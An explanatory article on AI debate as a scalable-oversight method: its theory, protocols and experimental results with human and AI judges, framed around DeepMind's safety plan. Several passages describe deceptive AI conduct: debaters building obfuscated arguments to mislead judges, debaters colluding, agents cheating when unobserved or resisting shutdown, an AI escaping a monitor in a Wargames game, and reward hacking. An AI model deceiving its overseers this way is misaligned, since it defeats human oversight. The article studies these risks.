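The experiments had gone worse than the theory suggested. They used existing language models that had not been trained to debate. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, weak AI judges were no more accurate with a debate than without one. The team thought the debaters' arguments were quite good and that the weakness lay with the judges, so it was training AI judges to imitate human judges better. It then planned to train the debaters through debate and check whether the results improved. The team used AI judges mainly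 to speed up research, and expected to use human judges when aligning a model in practice.

The team's commitment to debate thus rested more on theory than on experimental success. The team had a plausible explanation for the poor results but had not yet run the training that would test it.

The team grew by 39% in 2023 and, partway through 2024, had grown by another 37%. When asked about its size, the team said it had 30 to 50 people, depending on whom one counted, excluding staff who worked on the safety of current products. Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led it, with Shane Legg as executive sponsor.

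### Where the name came from

DeepMind's researchers were still using the common name, "scalable oversight", in July 2024, when *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024) presented the team's research on helping human raters. The August summary used "amplified oversight" instead, explaining that "scalable" can suggest a method that covers many situations, as monitoring has to, whereas the team aimed to judge any single situation well.

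The same summary still listed "scalable oversight" among the subteams, so the change was not yet complete. By 24 December 2024, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues had put the new name first in their post *Human-AI Complementarity*, with the old one as an alternative.

### What the 2025 paper kept and what it changed

In the August summary, the team also said it was revising its whole approach because its big bets did not necessarily amount to a systematic way of reducing risk. One gap was goal misgeneralisation, which even perfect oversight might not prevent. The team was working out the logical structure of the misalignment problem so that its research would cover the gaps, and the 2025 paper presented the result.

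Much of the 2025 paper's first line of defence was already in the 2018 work. Debate came from OpenAI. Leike and colleagues proposed using one AI to help judge the next, assumed that judging is easier than doing, and drew the comparison with NP. They introduced the problem with AlphaGo's move 37, as DeepMind's announcement did seven years later. They also listed adversarial training and uncertainty estimates as promising approaches. Legg and Tom Everitt co-wrote both papers, but Irving did not co-write the 2025 one.

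The biggest change was that DeepMind came to expect less from good feedback. Leike and colleagues meant reward modelling to be a "one-stop solution" for a whole class of safety problems, including agents that resist being switched off or cheat when nobody is watching. They recognised that an agent could behave badly even with a correct reward function. Shah and colleagues made this problem central to the plan by giving robust training its own place beside oversight. They also added the second line of defence, which borrows from computer security and treats the AI as an untrusted insider. MONA was another recent addition.

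The 2025 plan drops some earlier ambitions, including formal verification (mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour), which the 2018 paper listed among the ways to establish trust in an agent.

The plan also changed whose intent an AI should follow. The 2018 paper was about making one agent do what one user wants, whereas the 2025 paper uses the developer's intent as the standard.

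## How does debate work, and what has been proved about it?

The rules of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 have five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses (a zero-sum game), so training pushes each debater to win as often as possible.

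In one example, a person acting as judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater cannot find a way to change the judge's mind and resigns. Switching to Hawaii would not help Alice, because Bob only has to show that Bali is better than Alaska, her original answer.

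The rules penalize a debater for changing their mind, which would be odd in an ordinary discussion. A debater also needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's argument, whereas in competitive debating a speaker loses credit for leaving any of the opponent's points unanswered. Both rules keep the debate on a single line of argument. Both debaters are free to choose the true answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

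Debate favours honesty only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by task. If the claim holds, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. After training, developers could skip the debate and use the model's opening answer.

### Why one path can stand for a whole argument

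The full case for an answer is a tree of every relevant point, every objection to those points and every reply. The tree is usually far too large for a person to read, but a debate follows only a single path through it.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are between 1 and 1,024, and the judge has time to test only one number. The right answer is 172, but Alice says 173. She then has to say how many lie in each half of the range. She gives 97 for the lower half, which is correct, and 76 for the upper half, which has 75. Bob picks the upper half, and Alice has to split that in two as well. Her total is wrong, so at least one of her two figures must be wrong each time, and Bob always picks a wrong one. After ten splits they reach a single number, perhaps 1,001, which Alice has to call prime. The judge tests it, finds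 that it is 7 × 11 × 13, and Bob wins.

The tree has ten levels and 1,024 leaves, and the judge has checked ten additions and one leaf. With twenty levels there would be over a million leaves, but the judge would still check only one. If Alice had told the truth, every path would have ended in a true statement and Bob could not have won. The single path is good evidence about the whole tree because Bob had a strong incentive to steer it towards an error.

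But it is good evidence only if Bob can find the error. In this example, he has to count the primes in each half himself. Most of the later theory is about what happens when he can't do this.

### P, NP and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a simple computer program to find out how much a limited judge could settle through debate. Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work grows as the question gets longer. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go with perfect play.

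A judge working alone can handle problems in P. With one AI that supplies proofs, the judge can handle problems in NP. The 2018 theorem covers the case of two debaters. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer.

The short proof uses an earlier result that any PSPACE problem can be written in the form "there is a move x₀ such that for every reply x₁ there is a move x₂…", ending in a condition that is easy to check. Alice chooses the "there is" moves and Bob chooses the "for every" replies. If the statement is true, Alice can win whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can always defeat her.

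The theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters who play perfectly, which may require unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They took it to suggest that the judge's weakness need not limit what the AIs can learn to do. The protocol can also fail when Alice simulates a random process, because she can choose unlikely outcomes that each look plausible but together produce a very misleading result.

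### Cross-examination

A debate follows only one path, so a liar can give different answers on different paths. Suppose Alice says that a supplier may leave a contract "after the trial period". If Bob asks about the cost of leaving early, she says the trial lasts a year. If he asks whether the client is free to change supplier, she says it lasts a month. Either answer may be fine by itself, and the judge hears only one.

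Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), added cross-examination to deal with this. The system saves a copy of the debater who made a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has not seen the later debate, so it cannot tailor its answer to it. Alice must either fix the details of her story in advance, which lets Bob attack the false ones, or risk contradicting herself in front of the judge. With a language model, developers can get the same effect by removing the later messages from the model's input.

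In theory, cross-examination expands the set of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof can be exponentially long, too long for anyone to read or write out. But if separate copies of Alice have to agree about any line of it, her answers are as constrained as if she had written the whole proof down beforehand. This result still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

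Debate also saves the judge much of the reading. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge can decide any question that debate can efficiently decide while reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. For a calculation of about a million elementary logical steps, 23 bits are enough. Twenty give the location of the alleged error, and the other three give the value Alice wrote there and the two values it depends on. The proof again assumes all-powerful debaters, so it does not address how Bob finds the step to point to.

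### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the obfuscated arguments that stalled the experiments with human debaters. In debates about physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a false step that neither side could find, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them false, and the conclusion depends on all 100. Bob can only guess which step to challenge, so if the judge checks one step, the chance of finding the error is 1%. For a 90% chance, the judge would have to check 90 steps.

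The judge can't reject every argument in which Bob suspects an error he is unable to find, because Alice's 100 steps might all be true and a dishonest Bob could still claim to suspect one. Either way, the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't, and the step the judge checks is almost certainly correct. Siding with Alice in these cases means accepting obfuscated lies, while siding with Bob means rejecting long, honest arguments.

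Barnes and Christiano give a mathematical illustration using RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater says RSA-2048 is prime, picks a number X, and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but saying which would be a step towards factoring the number, which is far harder than testing whether it is prime. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain why a failure to find the factors proves so little. They had no such reply to the obfuscated physics arguments, which they could build for every physics question they studied.

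To make an obfuscated argument, a debater picks a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the sub-claim is true and that it supports the answer, then repeat the process many times. By the end they are very likely relying on several false claims, and they don't know which ones.

Honest arguments could look much the same. An expert may know an answer from long experience, using concepts that a layperson lacks. To win a debate, the expert has to rebuild the argument in small steps that the judge can follow, which may make it long and fragile. Some of the honest physics arguments would have required the judge to be at least 99% confident about individual steps, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

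They concluded that the theory had been too optimistic. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, which is far below NEXP. MA is roughly NP with a checker that may use random numbers.

### Doubly-efficient debate

One response is to drop the search through a tree and make Alice write out everything. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras took this approach in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The method is called doubly efficient because it is efficient for both the honest debater and the judge.

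Suppose a person could confirm an answer by following a procedure of T steps, some of which call for human judgement. Alice carries out the procedure and records each step. Bob names one recorded step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks it. With cross-examination, the honest debater needs at most on the order of T log T steps, which is slightly more than doing the task once. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. Both results hold even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

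This version assumes that people always give the same verdict on the same question, but another version allows them to disagree. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives an example in which an AI reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. She has to predict what share of human raters would agree about the flaw, and she says three quarters. If Bob objects, several raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three quarters.

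The guarantee is weaker here. The honest side wins with a probability of at least 60%, and developers can increase this by repeating the debate and taking the majority result. The final answer also must not be too sensitive to the raters' judgements. If a small change in those judgements can change the chance of a "yes" by up to K times as much, the number of human judgements needed grows with K². The researchers checked a version of this theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

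Doubly-efficient debate avoids the obfuscation problem because Bob can read the whole record. But it covers fewer problems than the 2018 protocol, because Alice must be able to produce a complete record in steps that people could check. A model that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Alice could easily list whether each number up to 1,024 is prime. No such list could exist for numbers with up to 300 digits, although the 2018 protocol would in theory count the primes among them in about a thousand splits.

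### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses the tree again, but Bob no longer has to find the false step. Alice, now the prover, answers the question and breaks her case into sub-claims. Bob, now the estimator, only has to say how likely the sub-claims are to be true.

Bob begins by giving a probability that the original claim is true. In each round, Alice says whether his estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims. Bob then gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false sub-claims. Alice chooses the sub-claim to examine next, usually the one where she thinks Bob's estimate is furthest from the truth. In the last round, a human judges a claim small enough to decide directly.

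Most of the payoff depends on whether Bob's estimates are consistent with each other. If he gave a claim a 30% chance of being true, but his estimates for its parts imply 80%, Alice can win up to the difference of 0.5 if she said 30% was too low. If she said it was too high, she loses that amount. In the last round, the human verdict replaces Bob's new estimate. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average when Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. Bob loses whatever she gains. Each round has more weight than the one before, so a debater who lies early and gets caught late loses more than they gained from the lie.

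In the earlier example of a 100-step argument with one false step, Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives every step a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance. Alice has to find a step where he is badly wrong, but she can't, because she doesn't know where the error is either. If she picks a true step, Bob's estimate was off by only 0.01, and that is about all she can win. So an argument whose flaw neither side can find now counts against the debater who made it.

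But Bob can say the same about an argument in which all 100 steps are true. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.01 off on each step, so Alice wins almost nothing for being right. No choice of payoffs in this scheme can separate the two cases, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues restrict the arguments that the prover can expect to win with.

The restriction is called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε. The 100-step argument has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in every step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. By contrast, ρ is 4 for the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be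 wrong. Bob therefore can't deny the conclusion without being off by about 0.25 on some studies, and Alice can win by pointing to one of them.

#### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem shows that if Alice answers honestly, can answer every sub-claim she raises, and uses a stable argument with d levels, she can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator, however powerful. It also shows that if she is dishonest, some estimator with limited extra computing power holds her average payoff to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly. A prover who is right 80% of the time therefore earns at most about 80% of what an honest one can. So if Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds as well as he can, Alice answers nearly every question correctly at equilibrium.

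The second half of the theorem does not need stability, so Bob can still defeat Alice when she is wrong, even if her argument is unstable. But the protocol becomes less useful, because it also rejects true answers for which she has no stable argument. Mathematical proofs are one example, since a single bad line can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might settle mathematical sub-claims with computer-checked proofs and keep debate for questions where many pieces of uncertain evidence support the same answer.

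The guarantee has some important gaps. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge may be wrong about any particular one. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs access to the true answers, so nobody could run it. The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims in a round, and this factor is already about a billion with ten sub-claims. A delicate argument remains difficult however Alice divides it. If she split the 100 steps into pairs over seven levels, each split would be 2-stable, but her guaranteed payoff would be only 1/256.

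An earlier version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are co-authors of the July 2026 version.

### A stronger guarantee and a limit

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then described a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob may object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, Alice loses. If he doesn't object, he picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

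Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her conclusion. If fewer than half do, at least 17 of the 66 must be false, and one picked at random has about a one in four chance of being false. If she says 50 of 99, a single false paper would reverse the result and Bob would have to check all 50. He can reject that argument as too sensitive, and he doesn't need to know which papers are false in either case.

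If an argument has d levels, each with a sensitivity of at most ρ, one debate has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching a false answer. For example, if an argument has three levels, a ρ of 4, and 99 sub-claims under each claim, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. One debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, so 293 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would catch it with 99% probability.

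This covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, since ρ measures the same property. The guarantee is better because it holds for every question and because following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Such an equilibrium should also be easier to reach in training than one in which Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better with the same kind of access to human judgement. If a protocol can use people's verdicts but no information about how they reach them, Bob and the judge together need a number of verdicts proportional to ρᵈ, counting those that Bob predicts for himself. All the earlier theory treats human judgement this way. The obfuscation problem therefore comes partly from the fragility of the arguments themselves, and cleverer rules alone will not remove it. To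 go further, researchers would have to assume something more about human judgement or exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) drops the second debater and studies how a single AI could prove its answer to the judge. Classical theorems about single provers fail when the answer depends on these sealed-off verdicts, so single-prover methods need extra structure. According to Li and colleagues, one recent set of single-prover results requires either a calculation that tolerates errors in a small fraction of the verdicts, or verdicts that follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is closely related to stability.

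### From theorem to training

These theorems describe debaters at equilibrium, but reinforcement learning may settle somewhere else or never settle. Irving and colleagues described how two debaters could both learn to be honest and then lose the ability to expose lies, because neither is telling any. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while. Irving and colleagues also had no proof that debaters who play nearly perfectly would be nearly honest.

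The guarantee for prover-estimator debate requires an estimator that responds well to whatever the prover is currently doing, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator, Bob, several times for each update to the prover, Alice. Training is also difficult when ρᵈ is large, because it has to run a great many debates before honesty has a noticeable advantage in payoff.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who don't know at first how the judge decides and have to learn it from the verdicts. In one example, the same question comes up repeatedly. It has two possible answers, and Alice can use either of two arguments. One makes the judge reach the right answer whatever Bob says, and the other makes the judge follow Bob. Alice picks an answer and an argument at random and keeps both until she loses. A quarter of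 the time, she starts with the wrong answer and the argument that makes the judge follow Bob. If Bob's reply happens to support her answer, she wins and keeps giving the wrong answer forever.

Under the usual objective, Bob has no reason either to reply like that or to avoid it. Earlier theory has each debater minimise its worst-case losses, and in the worst case Bob loses every round whatever he does. The problem disappears if his score depends on how far he fell short of the best he could have done. The expected number of wrong answers is then at most 1.5, however long the game continues.

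Even with that improvement, competition can be a poor way to learn. Lechner and colleagues constructed a case in which opposed debaters give the wrong answer in up to half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's standards make at most one mistake. These small, artificial examples show that a sound debate game can still train debaters poorly, but not how often language models would get stuck in this way. Lechner and colleagues also question the emphasis on computing power, since an AI's advantage over people may come mostly from what it has learned about the world.

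The results on faulty judges are more worrying for practice. Suppose a problem can be learned with at most d mistakes when every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, then on some problems any learner's mistakes grow in proportion to k × d. By contrast, in ordinary learning from examples, k wrong labels need not cause many more than k mistakes in the long run. If d is 20, a judge who errs in 1% of debates could leave the AI wrong in about 20% of them, give or take a constant factor.

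People also make systematic errors. The theorems treat people's verdicts on the smallest claims as the truth, so an honest debater can lose if most people share a misconception about such a claim. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* allows for raters who disagree with each other, but leaves open what happens when the verdicts on some questions are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also list systematic human error as an unsolved problem, and they expect a full safety case, of the kind outlined in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), to need experiments as well as proofs.

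Irving and colleagues recognized in 2018 that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that a debater who knows this can exploit it. They suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and training people to judge better. A majority vote helps when judges make different mistakes, but adding judges who all make the same mistake makes the wrong verdict more certain.

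## Does debate help judges in experiments?

The most important experiment for DeepMind's plan would have people judge debates between superhuman AIs and measure how often they pick the truth, but it is not yet possible. Researchers also need questions with known answers to tell whether the judge was right. They therefore put the judge at an artificial disadvantage to the debaters, usually in one of two ways.

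One way to give debaters an advantage over the judge is to hide information from the judge. For example, the debaters read a story, and the judge has to answer a question about it without reading it. This design, called information asymmetry, works with human judges and is easy to control. But the judge would understand the story if they could read it, while a superhuman AI might reason in ways its judge couldn't follow even with all the evidence.

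Other experiments use a weaker language model as the judge. The gap between judge and debaters is then one of skill, which is closer to the real problem. But weak and strong models have similar designs and learn from similar data, so the gap between them may be unlike the one between a person and a superhuman AI. A very weak model may also fail to follow arguments that any attentive person could follow.

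The results depend heavily on what researchers compare debate with. In direct answering, the judge sees only the question and the possible answers. In consultancy, the judge questions a single adviser, who is assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy imitates the worst case of RLHF, in which raters can't distinguish true outputs from false ones. Because half of the advisers argue for something false, consultancy is easy to beat, so a win over direct answering is better evidence for debate.

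### Stories the judge has not read

Much of the early work used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer and support it with up to three quotations. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. Workers did better when they also had the quotations. Adding the arguments did not help them further, and a quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

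One possible reason was that the writers had not replied to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes for each decision. Judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments, which was not a significant difference. In both studies the judges could search the story themselves, so the arguments had to improve on evidence they already had.

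The first positive result came from an experiment in which judges could not open the story. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debating team, to act as debaters and judges. The debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and by the end of a debate judges had seen an average of 3.5% of the story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round. Judges usually began with no idea which answer was right. They chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time.

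When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. An opponent who exposes lies is less useful if the judge can already spot them. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate to become more valuable as AI gets better at deception, although they compared only two levels of skill.

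In 46% of the human debates in which the judge chose wrongly, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence that a more skilled debater might have used. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their mind. Stronger debaters would omit important evidence less often, but they would also be better at defending false answers.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues got much better results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). GPT-4-Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The debates lasted three rounds, and the software again checked quotations against the story.

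| Method | Accuracy of AI judge | Accuracy of human judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answering without the story | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The human figures for consultancy and debate come from 21 judges and 47 questions. The AI judge was about 92% accurate when it could read the story itself, so debate recovered more than half of the accuracy the judge lost without the story.

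The experiments also tested whether persuasive debaters are dangerous, which matters because training would reward persuasion. As Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, the AI judge became more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more than the one with the wrong answer. More persuasive consultants, who argue without an opponent, made the judge less accurate.

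But much of the benefit came from the quotations. The AI judge did worse when the debaters couldn't quote. It did best when they could only quote, because arguing in their own words gave the debater with the wrong answer more room to mislead. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. These results agree with the first QuALITY study and with Irving's view that debates need facts a judge can check. They also limit what the 88% figure shows about debate in general, because many hard questions have no short text that settles them.

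### DeepMind's test on nine tasks

In DeepMind's own study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether these results would hold when the judge and debaters had the same information. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets, and each question had two possible answers. The experiments required about five million calls to language models.

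In three of the sets, including QuALITY, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In five others, everyone had the same text. These covered college-level subjects, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and very difficult science questions. In the ninth, everyone saw the same text and images. The debaters and consultants were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, and only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the questions with images.

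Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of task. The comparison with direct answering was less favourable:

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, article hidden from judge | Debate against direct answering, same text for everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
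| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The p-values give the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. On the questions with images, debate and direct answering again did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). Debate helped judges when the article was hidden, but they did better still when they could read it.

The middle two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, are the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. GPT-3.5 gained from debate, though the p-value was not far below the usual 5% threshold, and Gemini Pro 1.0 did not clearly gain. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate had a small advantage or none when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

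Debates with one round worked about as well as debates with three, although the theory relies on debaters answering each other. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments did not make the judge noticeably more accurate either. The researchers considered both results mildly discouraging for training, since picking persuasive arguments roughly imitates what training would do.

They also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly, 12 on logic questions and 12 on misconception questions. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Half of the 12 failures on misconception questions came from ambiguous wording that the dishonest debater exploited. The judge's reasoning was therefore a serious weakness, at least on logic questions, and better debaters would not necessarily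 have fixed it.

#### When the AI chooses its own side

A deployed AI would normally argue for an answer it chose itself. The study therefore included open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and open debate, in which one debater chooses an answer and the other must argue against that answer. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the correct answer on 88% of questions about an article hidden from the judge, 84% of questions where everyone saw the same text, and 71% of questions with images.

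In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to agree with the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the judge rejected somewhat more of the right answers but was much better at catching wrong ones.

An invented example shows why a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones matters more for training than its total accuracy. Suppose an AI answers 84 out of 100 questions correctly. A judge who always agrees with it is right 84% of the time, but gives every answer the same reward, so the rewards don't show which answers are right. Another judge accepts 76 of the 84 right answers and 8 of the 16 wrong ones. This judge is also right 84% of the time, but rewards about 90% of the right answers and only 50% of the wrong ones, a difference that training can use.

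#### Why the results differ from the QuALITY results

The two 2024 studies agree more than their headline results suggest. DeepMind also found that debate beat direct answering on QuALITY and the other tasks with a hidden article. A judge who hasn't read the story mostly has to guess, so even a few genuine quotations help a lot. The judge already has some relevant knowledge on an ordinary science or mathematics question, and a debate can add to that knowledge or distract from it. Khan and colleagues also ran a few tests without hidden information, using the same model as judge and debater, and found that debate had no advantage over direct answering.

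The studies differ on persuasion. DeepMind found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but the effect was smaller than on QuALITY alone and weakest when no information was hidden.

DeepMind's team suspected that the judges were the problem, because developers mostly train models to answer questions directly and seldom to assess a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* supports another explanation. In its experiments with untrained debaters, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic that is more capable overall may still not be better at this.

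### People with mistaken beliefs

The QuALITY judges had no opinions about the stories, but people often already have a view on the question they are judging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested debate with 507 participants in five experiments. The questions were about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as research on mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Each person chose between two statements, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The debaters had no special source to quote from, so the setup was closer than QuALITY to the situation DeepMind expects.

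Accuracy rose by about 16 points after debate but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group. This shows that debate can correct people's mistakes without hidden documents or checked quotations. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and more than two in five people still chose the false statement after the debate. On a related point that the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not a significant change. The best result came from weighted voting by groups, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

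AI judges started out more accurate than human judges and gained less from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports DeepMind's plan to use human judges more than it supports replacing them with a cheaper AI.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a more consistent advantage for debate over consultancy. All five types of judge, including people, assessed factual claims more accurately with debate. Language models that imitated particular human participants were the most accurate, reaching 78.5% when the debaters knew which participant was being imitated. Knowing the judge helped debaters inform the judge in this experiment, but it could also help them manipulate the judge.

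### How success changes with the size of the gap

Bootstrapping depends on how quickly oversight fails as the gap between one generation and the next grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games for every one lost. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side oversees the other, and gave each model separate ratings as overseer and as opponent.

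In debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are its opponents. In Mafia, villagers try to find a killer hidden among them. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a fault that another model planted in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story.

Engels and colleagues used the ratings to estimate the chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points stronger than the first trusted overseer. They allowed for a chain of intermediate overseers, each judging the next, and chose the chain length that worked best. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each succeed 80% of the time both succeed only 64% of the time.

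| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Success by guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% | 50% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Almost none |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Almost none |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Almost none |

At this gap, debate appears to be far ahead of the other games, but its estimated success rate is less than two percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. As the gap grows further, the estimate for debate levels off at about 50%, while the estimates for the other games continue to fall.

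The trends with model capability were more encouraging than the success rates. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges were much better at judging debates, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, but on a fourth, accuracy hardly changed with the capability of the judge or the debaters. If the first pattern holds for future models, improving the judge should raise accuracy even as the debaters improve. But the study used prompted models that had not been trained to deceive, and it assumed that the two debaters would sincerely oppose each other. Debaters that cooperated to mislead the judge could do much more damage.

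### What happens when the debaters train

Most of these experiments left out the training that the theory assumes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters on QuALITY, assigning each the wrong answer half the time. The judge's accuracy rose by about 4%. Rein's study of debates about code had mostly negative results.

A larger test came from DeepMind in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is RLHF with an AI judge in place of human raters. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained during the experiment. This setup imitates the plan's bootstrapping step. The researchers had the correct answers but used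 them only to measure results.

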